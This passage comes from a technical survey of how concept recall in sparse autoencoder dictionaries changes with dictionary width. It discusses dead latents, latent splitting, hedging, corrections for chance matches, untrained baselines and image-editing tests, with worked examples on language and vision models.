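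A dictionary became more than 50% likely to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by its number of live latents. The distinction between live and nominal width matters a great deal here, because Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the latents in their widest dictionary were dead:

| Nominal width | Dead latents | Live latents | One over live latents, as mentions per million tokens |
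|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0M | 0.97 |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7M | 0.37 |
| 34M | 65% | 12M | 0.09 |

Nominal width grows 32-fold from top to bottom, but the number of live latents grows only about 11-fold. When the team rescaled each concept's frequency $f$ by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided:

$$P(\text{found}) \approx g(f \times N_{\text{live}})$$

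Here $g$ is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of its input, and it reaches 0.5 when the input is slightly below 1. By this relation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

The relation also means that a coverage curve largely depends on how often the listed names occur. Suppose that, of 100 names, 40 appear more than once per million tokens, 30 fall between the first two thresholds in the table, 20 fall between the last two, and 10 are rarer still. If the thresholds were sharp, the three dictionaries would cover 40%, 70% and 90% of the list. If all 100 names were common, every dictionary would cover the whole list. A published coverage curve should therefore include the frequency of each concept.

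It is less clear whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAEs' training text or in Claude 3 Sonnet's. The two texts closely resembled each other, so a rare concept may lack a latent because the SAE was trained on few examples of it or because the model represents it weakly. The team could rule out the second explanation only where the model had clearly learned the concept, as with the boroughs.

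Nobody seems to have published the same count for open dictionaries. It could be done on Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries range from 16k to 1M latents. If the same relation held there and few latents were dead, the threshold would fall from about 61 mentions per million tokens at the smallest width to about one at the largest, low enough to include many cities, animals and foods.

### What the count leaves out

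Under Anthropic's rule, a concept can still count as found after its latent splits, because a latent for a subset of the concept is enough. The 1M dictionary has one "San Francisco" latent, which splits into two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. A rater could count San Francisco as found at all three widths. But if the eleven latents divided the mentions equally and had no false firings, each would have an F1 of only 0.17.

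The rule is also strict because it gives no credit for combinations of latents. The team points out that a dictionary with latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can identify New York City without a latent for it. The rule also misses a suitable latent that ranks sixth or lower on the test phrase. This could happen often, since up to 300 latents fire on an average token in these dictionaries.

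The most serious omission is example recall. Testing a single phrase cannot show whether a latent also fires on other mentions of the concept. The team had trouble measuring this because it is hard to generate unbiased text about a concept. As a basic check, they ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article through the model in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation each time. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one latent, and the bridge is very famous.

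Later work on open dictionaries suggests that the problem grows with width. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how reliably latents fire on text that fits them, which amounts to example recall for whatever each latent represents. Average sensitivity in Gemma Scope was 0.92 to 0.94 at 65k latents and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often the latents fire, so the rarer latents in wider dictionaries don't fully explain it.

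Rare features may fare worse in wider dictionaries. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 at a width of 3,072 to 0.585 at 12,288, while that of common features fell from 0.998 to 0.956. The number of active latents grew along with width, so width may not be the only cause. The SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens, but short training does not explain the decline, which was smaller in SAEs trained on even fewer tokens.

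In Anthropic's count, the concepts gained with extra width are rare ones. If the latents for these concepts miss a third or more of the cases, the count will overstate how useful the wide dictionary is for tasks such as finding every mention of a small town. The count may still be correct that the dictionary has a latent for the town.

Even when the count of concepts rises, a wider dictionary can lose latents that a narrower one had. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader looked in the 34M dictionary for latents related to 22 safety-relevant ones from the 1M dictionary, and found them for only seven. The tally depends on one person's judgement, and an outsider can search only what Anthropic published, so some of the other 15 may also have related latents in the 34M dictionary.

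### Stitching latents into a narrower dictionary

Some latents in a wide dictionary represent concepts that a narrow one lacks, and others split concepts that the narrow one already has. Anthropic's team saw likely cases of both. In addition to the San Francisco split, they found a group of earthquake latents in the 4M and 34M dictionaries with no counterpart among the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary.

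Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, tested this more systematically on GPT-2 Small. They took a dictionary of 1,536 latents and added its latents one at a time to a dictionary of 768, then measured how the mean squared error (MSE) of the reconstruction changed. Let $r$ be what the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct on some input, $z$ the added latent's activation and $d$ its unit decoder direction. Leaving aside small adjustments to the decoder offset, the squared error changes by

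$$\lVert r - zd \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(r \cdot d)$$

Adding the latent reduces the squared error when $r \cdot d$ is more than half of $z$. For instance, if the latent adds 1.0 along its direction and the narrow dictionary's reconstruction is short by 0.7 in that direction, the squared error falls by 0.4. If the reconstruction is short by only 0.2, adding the latent overshoots and the squared error rises by 0.6.

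One latent in the wider dictionary fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrow dictionary, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent fires, the narrow dictionary's error rises by 0.589 and the wider dictionary's by 0.293, so the narrow dictionary is evidently failing to capture something in those inputs.

Bussmann and Leask summarise their results as about 35% novel latents and 65% that capture similar information to the smaller dictionary. It would be natural to assume that the 35% are the latents that reduced the error. In fact they sort latents by cosine similarity: a latent is novel if its decoder direction has a similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the narrow dictionary. The effect on error serves to validate that cut-off:

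| Latents in the 1,536 dictionary | Similarity at most 0.7 | Similarity above 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the latent lowers the error | 628 | 281 | 909 |
| Adding the latent raises the error | 29 | 598 | 627 |
| Total | 657 | 879 | 1,536 |

Nearly all the novel latents lower the error, but so do about a third of the others. The share of novel latents in this pair is 43% by the similarity rule and would be 59% if every latent that lowered the error counted as novel. Neither figure matches the 35% that Bussmann and Leask report, and they give no breakdown behind that number. The 35/65 split is therefore best treated as a rough division for small GPT-2 dictionaries.

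The cut-off also has to change between models. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 when they applied the method to Gemma Scope. Because the share depends so much on the cut-off, it is hard to compare across models.

The novel latents add information. Adding all 657 to the narrow dictionary at once lowered its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% gap between the two dictionaries. However, the combined dictionary is less sparse, and a higher L0 usually lowers the error by itself.

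The larger difficulty for concept recall is that a novel latent may represent something nobody would think to list, such as "make sure", while a latent that restates existing information can still add a listed concept. In a reply under their post, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday latent in the dictionary of width 768 that splits into latents for the individual days at width 49,152. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the day latents' directions, so the stitching test might class many of the day latents as restatements. Even so, the wider dictionary could match seven more concepts on a list that includes Monday to Sunday, or one fewer on a list that includes "weekday".

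Leask and colleagues found that even latents for named individuals may be made up of more general parts. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke down the latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A wider dictionary that gains an Einstein latent may therefore provide a more convenient way to represent a combination that a narrower dictionary could already express.

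### Hedging as a second source of gains

Extra width can also improve existing latents by reducing hedging. Chanin and colleagues isolated the effect by training an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs. The second fired on 20% of the inputs where the first was present and 10% of those where it was absent. With a weak sparsity penalty, the latent mixed the two features. An SAE with two latents learned both correctly with the same penalty.

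A small calculation shows how this can raise concept recall. Suppose the single latent has enough of the second feature mixed in to fire weakly whenever that feature occurs alone, and any activation above zero counts as firing. For the first feature, the latent then fires correctly on 25% of inputs and wrongly on another 7.5%, which gives an F1 of 0.87. Its F1 for the second feature is 0.56. With a pass mark of 0.9, neither concept counts as found in the SAE with one latent, and both do in the SAE with two.

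The gain is less certain when one feature never occurs without the other. Then the single latent again mixed in some of the second feature, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help. But giving the second feature its own latent leads to absorption, as in the earlier toy model. As the dictionary widens, the latent for a general concept can therefore go from mixing in another feature to failing to fire on some examples of the concept, without being clean at any width.

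To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used the same method as in the CSS example, but added 64 latents, halfway through 500 million tokens of training. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s decoder direction in the extended dictionary and in the unextended copy, and $L$ is the original number of latents, the hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big)$$

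$P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the span of the 64 new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. The measure uses the decoder because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

The widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and hedging was worst at 4,096 latents and below. L0 had a much smaller effect than width.

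Adding 64 latents at every width may exaggerate this trend, because 64 is half of a 128-latent dictionary but a thousandth of a 65,536-latent one. Since $h$ is a mean over all the original latents, it would fall with width even if each new latent disturbed the same number of neighbours. At a width of 8,192, the hedging degree rose with the number of latents added, up to about 250. Repeating the experiment with additions proportional to width would show how much of the decline remains.

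If most of it does, gains from reduced hedging should be largest among narrow dictionaries. SAEBench starts at 4k latents and Gemma Scope's series at 16k, so recall curves from either would show only the later part of the improvement.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to reduce both hedging and absorption without changing the width. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two effects could cancel out in the right proportion. In a Matryoshka SAE, the weight on the inner subsets' losses controls this balance. A high weight favours hedging, while a weight of zero gives an ordinary SAE, which is prone to absorption. In a toy model with three equally common specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked well for all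 three.

They then trained SAEs of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with five nested subsets and ten seeds for each setting. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step to a smaller subset gave better sparse-probing and TPP scores than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE. If a comparison of widths held these weights fixed, an apparent effect of width could therefore come from poorly balanced weights.

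### Better descriptions are not wider coverage

SAEBench's automated-interpretability score generally rose from 4k to 65k latents in every design, but it doesn't measure whether wider dictionaries gain concepts. Karvonen and colleagues have a language model describe a selected latent from texts that activate it. The model then gets a mix of other activating texts and random controls, and uses its description to predict which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

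The score is an average over latents and doesn't use a list of concepts. A dictionary in which every latent fired on a different use of the comma could score very well and have none of the concepts on a list. The test also penalizes low example recall only slightly for rare concepts, because few of the random texts will contain the cases the latent misses.

The confusion arises when someone looks for a concept by searching the descriptions. Here is an invented example with Camden, a London borough that appears 100 times in some test text:

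| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the relevant latent | places in London | Camden Market |
| Camden mentions on which it fires | 95 | 15 |
| Other firings | 1,900 | 0 |
| F1 for Camden | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Found by searching for "Camden" | no | yes |

Both descriptions may be accurate, and both latents fail a pass mark of 0.5. The search still shows a gain, because the wide dictionary's description is specific enough to contain the word. The wide dictionary would also have many more descriptions to search, and some will mention a listed name by accident. Anthropic's procedure limits these accidental matches, since the rater reads five explanations per concept at every width. It does less to prevent gains from more specific descriptions, because a latent for Camden Market represents a subset of Camden and could pass.

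Searching descriptions is still a sensible way to find candidates. The remedy is to run labelled mentions of Camden through the dictionary and report precision and example recall for each candidate.

### Which lists and rules favour width

Gains are most likely for concepts whose frequency is close to one over the number of live latents. Lists of named entities usually contain many such concepts, because a few names are very common and most are rare. First letters and parts of speech are far more frequent than this, so a wider dictionary adds little for them.

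The same reasoning suggests that a gain can be temporary. Suppose a city appears twice per million tokens and its best-known district once per ten million. By Anthropic's relation, the city should get a latent at roughly half a million live latents, and the district at roughly ten million. Between those widths, one latent may cover the city well. Above ten million, district latents start to replace the city latent on some of the city's cases, and single-latent F1 may fall again. A list of cities with similar frequencies could give a curve that rises and then falls, and a list with mixed frequencies could give almost any shape. This may be one reason the top-latent probing results on GPT-2 varied so much by dataset.

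A precision rule would still count the city after this, as it did concept A in the invented example. Anthropic's rule would too, as long as an explanation mentioned the city or the district. Either rule suits someone who wants reliable examples of a concept and can tolerate missed cases. Someone who needs to catch every mention should also require high example recall, and should expect a smaller gain from the same dictionaries.

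## Comparing rules on the same dictionaries and subtracting chance matches

In a wider dictionary, there are more latents to test against each concept, so some of the additional matches may be due to chance. Researchers can estimate how many by applying the same matching rule where no real match should exist. Klotz and colleagues did this while comparing several matching rules on the same image dictionaries. For one SAE design, scores rose with width under one rule and fell under another.

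### How chance matches grow with width

Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a concept, but each of its $W$ latents has a small probability $p$ of passing the rule by luck, independently of the others. The probability of a false match is then

$$c = 1-(1-p)^W$$

If an irrelevant latent has a probability of $p = 0.00001$ of passing the rule for a given concept, the chance that at least one passes is about 15% at 16,384 latents, 48% at 65,536 and nearly 100% at 1,048,576. The rule would therefore count almost every concept as found in the widest dictionary, whatever that dictionary had learned.

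If a share $r$ of the listed concepts have real latents, the measured concept recall is

$$R = r + (1-r)\,c$$

This is what happens when the true share is one half at every width:

| Width | Chance of a false match, $c$ | Measured recall, $R$ | $R - c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 65,536 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without a correction, the flat curve appears to rise. Subtracting $c$ makes it appear to fall, because a concept with a real latent counts as found whether or not another latent also passes by chance. The right correction is $(R-c)/(1-c)$, which gives 0.50 at the first two widths. At the widest, $R$ and $c$ are both too close to 1 to tell apart using a list of any realistic length.

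Real latents are not independent. Many are near-duplicates, so $W$ overstates the number of separate chances. The probability $p$ also changes with width, because at a fixed L0 the average latent in a wider dictionary fires less often. For a concept with 20 positive tokens, a latent that fires on 20 tokens could reach an F1 of 0.5 by chance, but one that fires on 10,000 tokens could not.

The risk of a chance match also depends on the score. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) reports that the closest of 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with a given direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would reach only about 0.08, and the closest of a million about 0.10. Random directions are therefore very unlikely to pass a cosine threshold of 0.7, but chance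 matches can still pass an F1 rule applied to a handful of positive examples.

Matching concepts to groups of latents creates more opportunities for chance matches. A 16,384-latent dictionary contains about 730 billion possible groups of three. A greedy search, which adds one latent at a time, tries only a tiny fraction of them, but it still tries more candidates than a single-latent rule.

### Three ways to estimate the chance score

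One way to correct for chance matches is to apply the same matching rule to an untrained dictionary with random weights and the same width and sparsity. The resulting recall reflects more than chance, because similar inputs produce similar activations and so tend to make the same random latents fire.

By a rough calculation, if an attribute is present in 10% of 6,000 images and 32 latents fire at random on each image, the best F1 would be about 0.17 with a dictionary of 128 latents but only about 0.04 with 4,096, because each latent fires on far fewer images. In contrast, Klotz and colleagues found that the score of an untrained SAE rose steadily between these widths on both of their datasets and for both image models. Much of that score probably comes from structure in the model's activations, which a larger set of random directions is more likely to pick up.

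To estimate the best score expected by chance, a researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search and record the best score. Shuffling preserves each latent's firing rate and each concept's number of positives but removes any real relation between them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this test on a dictionary of 32k latents for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They were looking for latents that were more active when the model answered introspective questions in philosophical vocabulary than when it gave practical instructions. They divided the answers at random 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in mean activation over all latents. Using the largest difference accounts for the size of the dictionary.

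Shuffling has to keep related examples together, because neighbouring tokens in a text tend to share a topic and neighbouring pixels in a satellite image tend to share a climate. If a researcher shuffles them separately, an irrelevant latent that fires in clusters can look significant. In Benson and colleagues' work, three latents for woody vegetation fired in places that largely followed published climate and biome maps. But random compact subdivisions of forest areas, matched in size, agreed with those maps about as well.

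The third remedy is to select a latent on one half of the labelled data and score it on the other half. A latent that matched by chance on the first half would have to match by chance again on the second, and since the rule tests only one latent there, the chance of a false match no longer grows with $W$. Wide dictionaries can still score worse, because they contain more irrelevant latents that might be selected instead of the right one. Splitting the data also leaves a concept that has 20 positives with only 10 in each half. It doesn't remove incidental correlations that hold in both halves, such as the one that let a latent for computer terms help detect the phrase "living room".

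*RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that folds proteins, combines these remedies. It gives a latent a label only if the latent predicts a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does. Its list of concepts has 562 for single positions in a protein and 8,714 for whole proteins. Under this rule, 13.7% of the trained latents received a label, compared with 1.1% of the untrained ones. These percentages measure the share of latents labeled, not concept recall, but they suggest that few of the labels are due to chance.

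Instead of subtracting chance matches, the researcher can use repeated shuffles to set a pass mark for each concept and width, at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. About 5% of the concepts without a real latent will then pass by chance at every width. But the pass mark can rise with width, so a mediocre but real latent may pass in a narrow dictionary and fail in a wide one.

### Deciding what to leave untrained

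An "untrained" baseline can mean several things. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with one half frozen at its random starting values. In one version the decoder was frozen and the encoder learned as usual. In another the encoder directions were frozen, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learned. They then ran SAEBench's k=1 probes, for which guessing gives 0.50. For BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 225, accuracy was:

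| SAE | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.70 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.70 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.65 |

A probe uses only the SAE's activations, and the encoder that produces them is still trained when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen-decoder result does not estimate chance. It shows that good probing accuracy does not require learned decoder directions. The frozen-encoder SAE is closer to an untrained dictionary, and it achieved three quarters of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

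Korznikov and colleagues conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, since some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. They tested only one width on this model, so their experiment does not show how the inflation grows with width. Size may not explain most of it, because Karvonen and colleagues got the same 0.65 from the 2,304 coordinates of the activation vector at this layer, which suggests that 32 times as many random candidates may have added little. The two studies used different training set-ups, though, and running the frozen-encoder baseline at several widths would show how much size contributes.

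A researcher can also randomise the model's weights and train the dictionary normally. *InterPLM* (2024) did this for a protein language model, using F1 to match latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations. With random weights, no latent matched a biological concept from the list, but hundreds were strongly associated with single amino acids, the units of the model's input. This control separates what the model has learned from what is already in its input. It could matter for first letters, which depend only on the current token.

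### Coverage of land-cover classes

Benson and colleagues compared trained and untrained dictionaries on a measure close to concept recall. They counted how many of 159 classes on published maps, such as cropland or a soil type, had at least one matching latent. They scored matches by AUC and treated a latent that was inactive on a class the same as one that was active on it. Their data came from AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel in 64 numbers. All the dictionaries had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per pixel.

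| Classes covered, out of 159 | AUC at least 0.60 | AUC at least 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| Frozen random decoder, trained encoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained dictionary | 120 | 88 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
| The 64 original coordinates | 151 | 147 |

At the lower pass mark, the BatchTopK SAE has a concept recall of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the untrained dictionary. With the correction for chance, the BatchTopK SAE gets credit for about half of the 39 classes that the untrained dictionary misses. The gap between them widens from 20 classes to 28 at the stricter mark, so the lower mark understates the benefit of training. Each row is a single run, so small differences, such as the one between the ReLU SAE and the untrained dictionary at 0.65, mean little.

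The original coordinates do best, although there are only 64 of them. A latent that is silent on most pixels must fire on at least 30% of a class's pixels to reach an AUC of 0.65, and the average latent here fires on only 1.6% of all pixels. A coordinate that varies everywhere can reach that AUC for many classes at once. The score is therefore higher for latents that respond broadly, and at a fixed L0 the average latent fires on fewer pixels as the dictionary widens.

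Effective monosemanticity, another measure in the same study, shows how strongly the choice of score affects inflation. It gives each matching latent a credit of one divided by the number of concept groups it matches, then adds up the credits. The total can therefore grow with the number of latents even if no concept has a better match. For an untrained dictionary, it rose from 16.3 at 64 latents to 133.4 at 1,024, but when divided by width it fell from 0.25 to 0.13. Benson and colleagues decided not to use the measure, partly because of this dependence on width and partly because a frozen random decoder scored higher (167.4) than a trained BatchTopK SAE (149.1).

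### Two matching rules for birds and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues measured the effect of width with a correction for chance. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs at six widths, doubling from 128 to 4,096. The activations came from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The CUB dataset has photographs of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO has everyday scenes labeled for 80 object categories. All designs except JumpReLU kept 32 active latents per image, about the average number of attributes per bird.

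Their one-to-one rule is the best-F1 search described earlier. It lets several attributes share a latent, and at widths of 128 and 256 some must, because there are fewer latents than bird attributes.

Their coalition rule allows up to three latents. It selects each one by an F-score that can favour precision over example recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{example recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{example recall}}$$

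With $\beta = 1$ this is F1, and the researchers recommend $\beta = 0.5$. The procedure, which they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, works as follows:

1. Start with the attribute's positive images as the target.
2. Find the latent whose firings best match the target by $F_{0.5}$.
3. Join it to the group by OR.
4. If the group's F1 on the original labels has not improved, discard the new latent and stop.
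5. Otherwise, remove the images on which the new latent fires from the target, and return to step 2 unless the group already has three latents.

Step 5 makes the latents complementary. An image the group already covers is no longer a positive, so firing on it counts against the next candidate.

An invented example shows why precision matters. An attribute has 100 positive images, and there are three candidate latents:

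| Latent | True firings | False firings | F1 | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 75 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Narrow 1 | 40 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Narrow 2 | 38 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The two narrow latents never fire on the same image. The broad one covers 30 of the positives of each, plus 15 that neither covers, and none of the false firings overlap. Selecting by $F_{0.5}$ picks both narrow latents, for a group F1 of 0.86, and stops because adding the broad one would reduce it. Selecting by F1 starts with the broad latent. Adding the narrow ones raises F1 to only 0.75, because a group joined by OR keeps all 50 of the broad latent's false firings.

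The paper's formula for the final score has AND where the algorithm uses OR. Anyone reproducing the results should follow the algorithm, because latents chosen to cover different images rarely fire together.

The order of selection matters a great deal in larger groups. Klotz and colleagues also tried joining the latents with the highest individual F1 scores, without checking whether they complemented one another. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, with groups of up to ten latents and the untrained score subtracted, the mean F1 was:

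| Method | Width 256 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest individual F1 scores | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Coalition rule | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Coalition scores levelled off beyond three latents, so the researchers set the limit at three. When they allowed up to 20 latents on a TopK SAE, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

### How the scores changed with width

At each width, Klotz and colleagues subtract the mean F1 that an untrained SAE gets under the same matching rule. On the bird attributes, the corrected coalition scores changed as follows:

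| Design | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | peaks sharply at 512 |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | peaks at 256, drops at 512, then partly recovers |
| TopK | rises to 2,048, drops at 4,096 | rises for the most part up to 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | rises to 4,096 |

For the JumpReLU SAEs on CLIP, the one-to-one score fell slowly with width, while the coalition score rose after an early dip. Both scores used the same dictionaries, images and labels, so differences in L0 or training cannot explain why they diverge. The natural explanation is splitting, since the coalition rule can recombine the parts of an attribute.

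The rise in the coalition score is stronger evidence than the fall in the one-to-one score, because subtracting the untrained score can overcorrect a mean, just as it can overcorrect concept recall. Suppose an attribute has a real latent with an F1 of 0.8 at every width, while the best untrained latent improves from 0.1 to 0.3 as the dictionary widens. The corrected score then drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The untrained score rises with width under both rules, so the subtraction could explain part of the one-to-one decline, but the coalition score rose despite the subtraction.

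On COCO, most curves rose and then levelled off with both image models. JumpReLU on CLIP levelled off at about 2,048 latents. On DINOv2, JumpReLU's corrected score was close to zero at 128 and 256 latents, and it approached the scores of the other designs only from 512. Scores were higher on COCO than on birds, which the researchers attribute to COCO's shorter list of more distinct concepts.

The early peaks on birds may be due more to the amount of training data than to width. CUB's training set has only about 6,000 images, each supplying one activation vector, whereas SAEBench used 500 million tokens. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the two designs whose matching scores peaked early, also reconstructed held-out bird images less well as width grew, which Klotz and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. On COCO, a more varied dataset, reconstruction kept improving with width and neither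 design showed an early peak. A larger set of bird photographs might therefore move the peaks to greater widths or remove them.

The results are also hard to extend to language models. The widest of these dictionaries has 4,096 latents, the narrowest width in SAEBench. Most scores appear only as plots of means over attributes, so readers cannot work out how many attributes passed a given threshold. The two rules' disagreement on the JumpReLU SAEs still shows that a reversal can happen, but not how common reversals are at 16k latents and above.

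Klotz and colleagues also tested a standard greedy method that selects latents by their activation values instead of reducing them to on or off. On COCO, with three latents, it was competitive with the coalition rule at small and moderate widths, but the coalition rule overtook it at the largest. On birds, the greedy method's corrected scores stayed near zero, and its one-latent version did worse on trained SAEs than on untrained ones. The comparison somewhat favours the coalition rule, because that rule selects latents with a score close to the one used to judge them.

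No method performed nearly as well as a linear probe trained on the original activations of the bird images. Single latents also did worse than a probe on first letters.

### Testing matches by editing the image

A high F1 shows that a latent fires on images with the right label, but the latent may be responding to something that usually appears with the labelled object. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, the best match for "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. Such a mismatch lowers F1 only when the labelled images include enough tennis scenes without a ball.

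Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image-editing model changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After automatic and manual checks, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. For each pair they recorded whether a matched group switched on or off:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the group fires only after the edit} \\ -1 & \text{if it fires only before the edit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

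The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is the mean $\delta$ for the attributes the edits add minus the mean $\delta$ for those they remove:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \bar\delta_{\text{add}} - \bar\delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose the "spotted" group fires on 20% of the birds before the edit and 60% after it, while the "solid" group falls from 70% to 40%. The score is then $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$, out of a possible 2. The COCO edits only remove objects, so the maximum score on COCO is 1. Choosing the latents on the original labelled images and testing them on edited ones also guards against chance matches. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both datasets.

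At larger widths, this test's results often differed from F1's. On CLIP bird images, TopK matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO with CLIP, both scores rose until about 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, TAPAScore declined for TopK and BatchTopK while matching held steady or improved. For JumpReLU, TAPAScore declined only at 4,096. Reconstruction on COCO was still improving at these widths, so overfitting like that seen on birds does not explain the decline.

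One possible reason is that latents in a wider dictionary respond to more specific combinations, such as a tennis match with its court, players and ball. Such a latent may match the label "ball" well and still fire when the ball is gone. This would be a failure if the goal is to learn what the latent detects, but perhaps not if it is only to retrieve images likely to contain a ball.

The decline depended on the SAE design and the image model. With CLIP on COCO, Matryoshka SAEs kept improving until 2,048 latents, although their TAPAScores were lower overall than those of other designs. With DINOv2, the decline was mild on COCO, while on birds BatchTopK stayed fairly stable and Matryoshka did best at the largest widths. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise, which fits their CLIP results better than their DINOv2 results.

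The edits are not perfect. When the researchers rechecked bird pairs that their automatic filter had accepted, they rejected 10.7% of them. Groups matched to attributes that an edit should not have changed also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. These rates varied little with width, so they probably don't explain the large drops, but they make small differences in TAPAScore hard to interpret.

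Klotz and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries with higher matching scores had higher TAPAScores, treating each combination of design and width as one data point. On birds, the correlation was positive under every rule and strongest when the coalition rule selected latents by $F_{0.5}$. On COCO, it was close to zero for the coalition rules and negative for the one-to-one rule, so dictionaries with better single-latent matches tended to respond less well when the object disappeared. There were only 24 data points, from four designs at six widths, and the negative correlation may largely reflect width, since wider dictionaries on COCO tended to have higher F1 and lower TAPAScores. Even so, choosing a dictionary for COCO by one-to-one F1 would tend to favor one whose latents match the labels well but respond poorly to the objects themselves.

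## Testing whether a rule gives width-stable estimates

When two matching rules disagree about how width affects recall on the same dictionaries, one of them may be responding to the number of latents rather than to the concepts. A rule is width-stable if its result for a concept changes only when the dictionary's representation of that concept has changed in the respect the researcher wants to measure. A flat curve of recall against width does not prove that a rule is width-stable, because a rule that counts every concept as found in every dictionary also produces a flat curve.

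### Planted changes

We therefore have to judge stability together with validity. A valid rule finds few concepts in an untrained dictionary of any width, and its estimate changes when a trained dictionary loses or gains a concept. One way to check this is to alter a dictionary by hand, so that the right answer is known in advance.

Suppose a 16k dictionary has one latent that fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. Both rules below have a pass mark of 0.8 on F1:

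| Planted change | One latent | Up to three latents joined by OR |
|---|---|---|
| Add 49,152 latents whose activations are shuffled across texts | still found | still found |
| Delete every latent that fires on the concept | lost | lost |
| Divide the latent's firings at random between two latents | lost | still found |

The first change brings the dictionary to 65k latents without adding any information. Any concept that starts to pass is a chance match, so this test should include concepts that the original dictionary lacks. The last change leaves two latents with an F1 of 0.67 each. The rules give different results, and both are correct, because no single latent captures the whole concept any more but the two together still detect it.

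Training changes a dictionary in more complicated ways than these tests cover, so a rule that passes them still needs testing on real dictionaries. Failing them is enough to make a rule unsuitable for comparing widths.

### Kept, lost, gained and never found

A test on real dictionaries can follow these steps:

1. Fix the concept list, the labelled examples and the pass marks before scoring anything. Select latents on one half of the examples and score them on the other.
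2. Choose dictionaries with the same design, layer and L0, and include two training seeds for at least one width.
3. Score every concept at every width under at least one single-latent rule and one group rule. Score untrained dictionaries in the same way.
4. For each pair of widths, sort the concepts into kept, lost, gained and never found.
5. Inspect the lost concepts for splitting and absorption.

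Here is an invented result for 100 concepts:

| | Found in the wide dictionary | Not found in the wide dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the narrow dictionary | 60 kept | 12 lost | 72 |
| Not found in the narrow dictionary | 15 gained | 13 never found | 28 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

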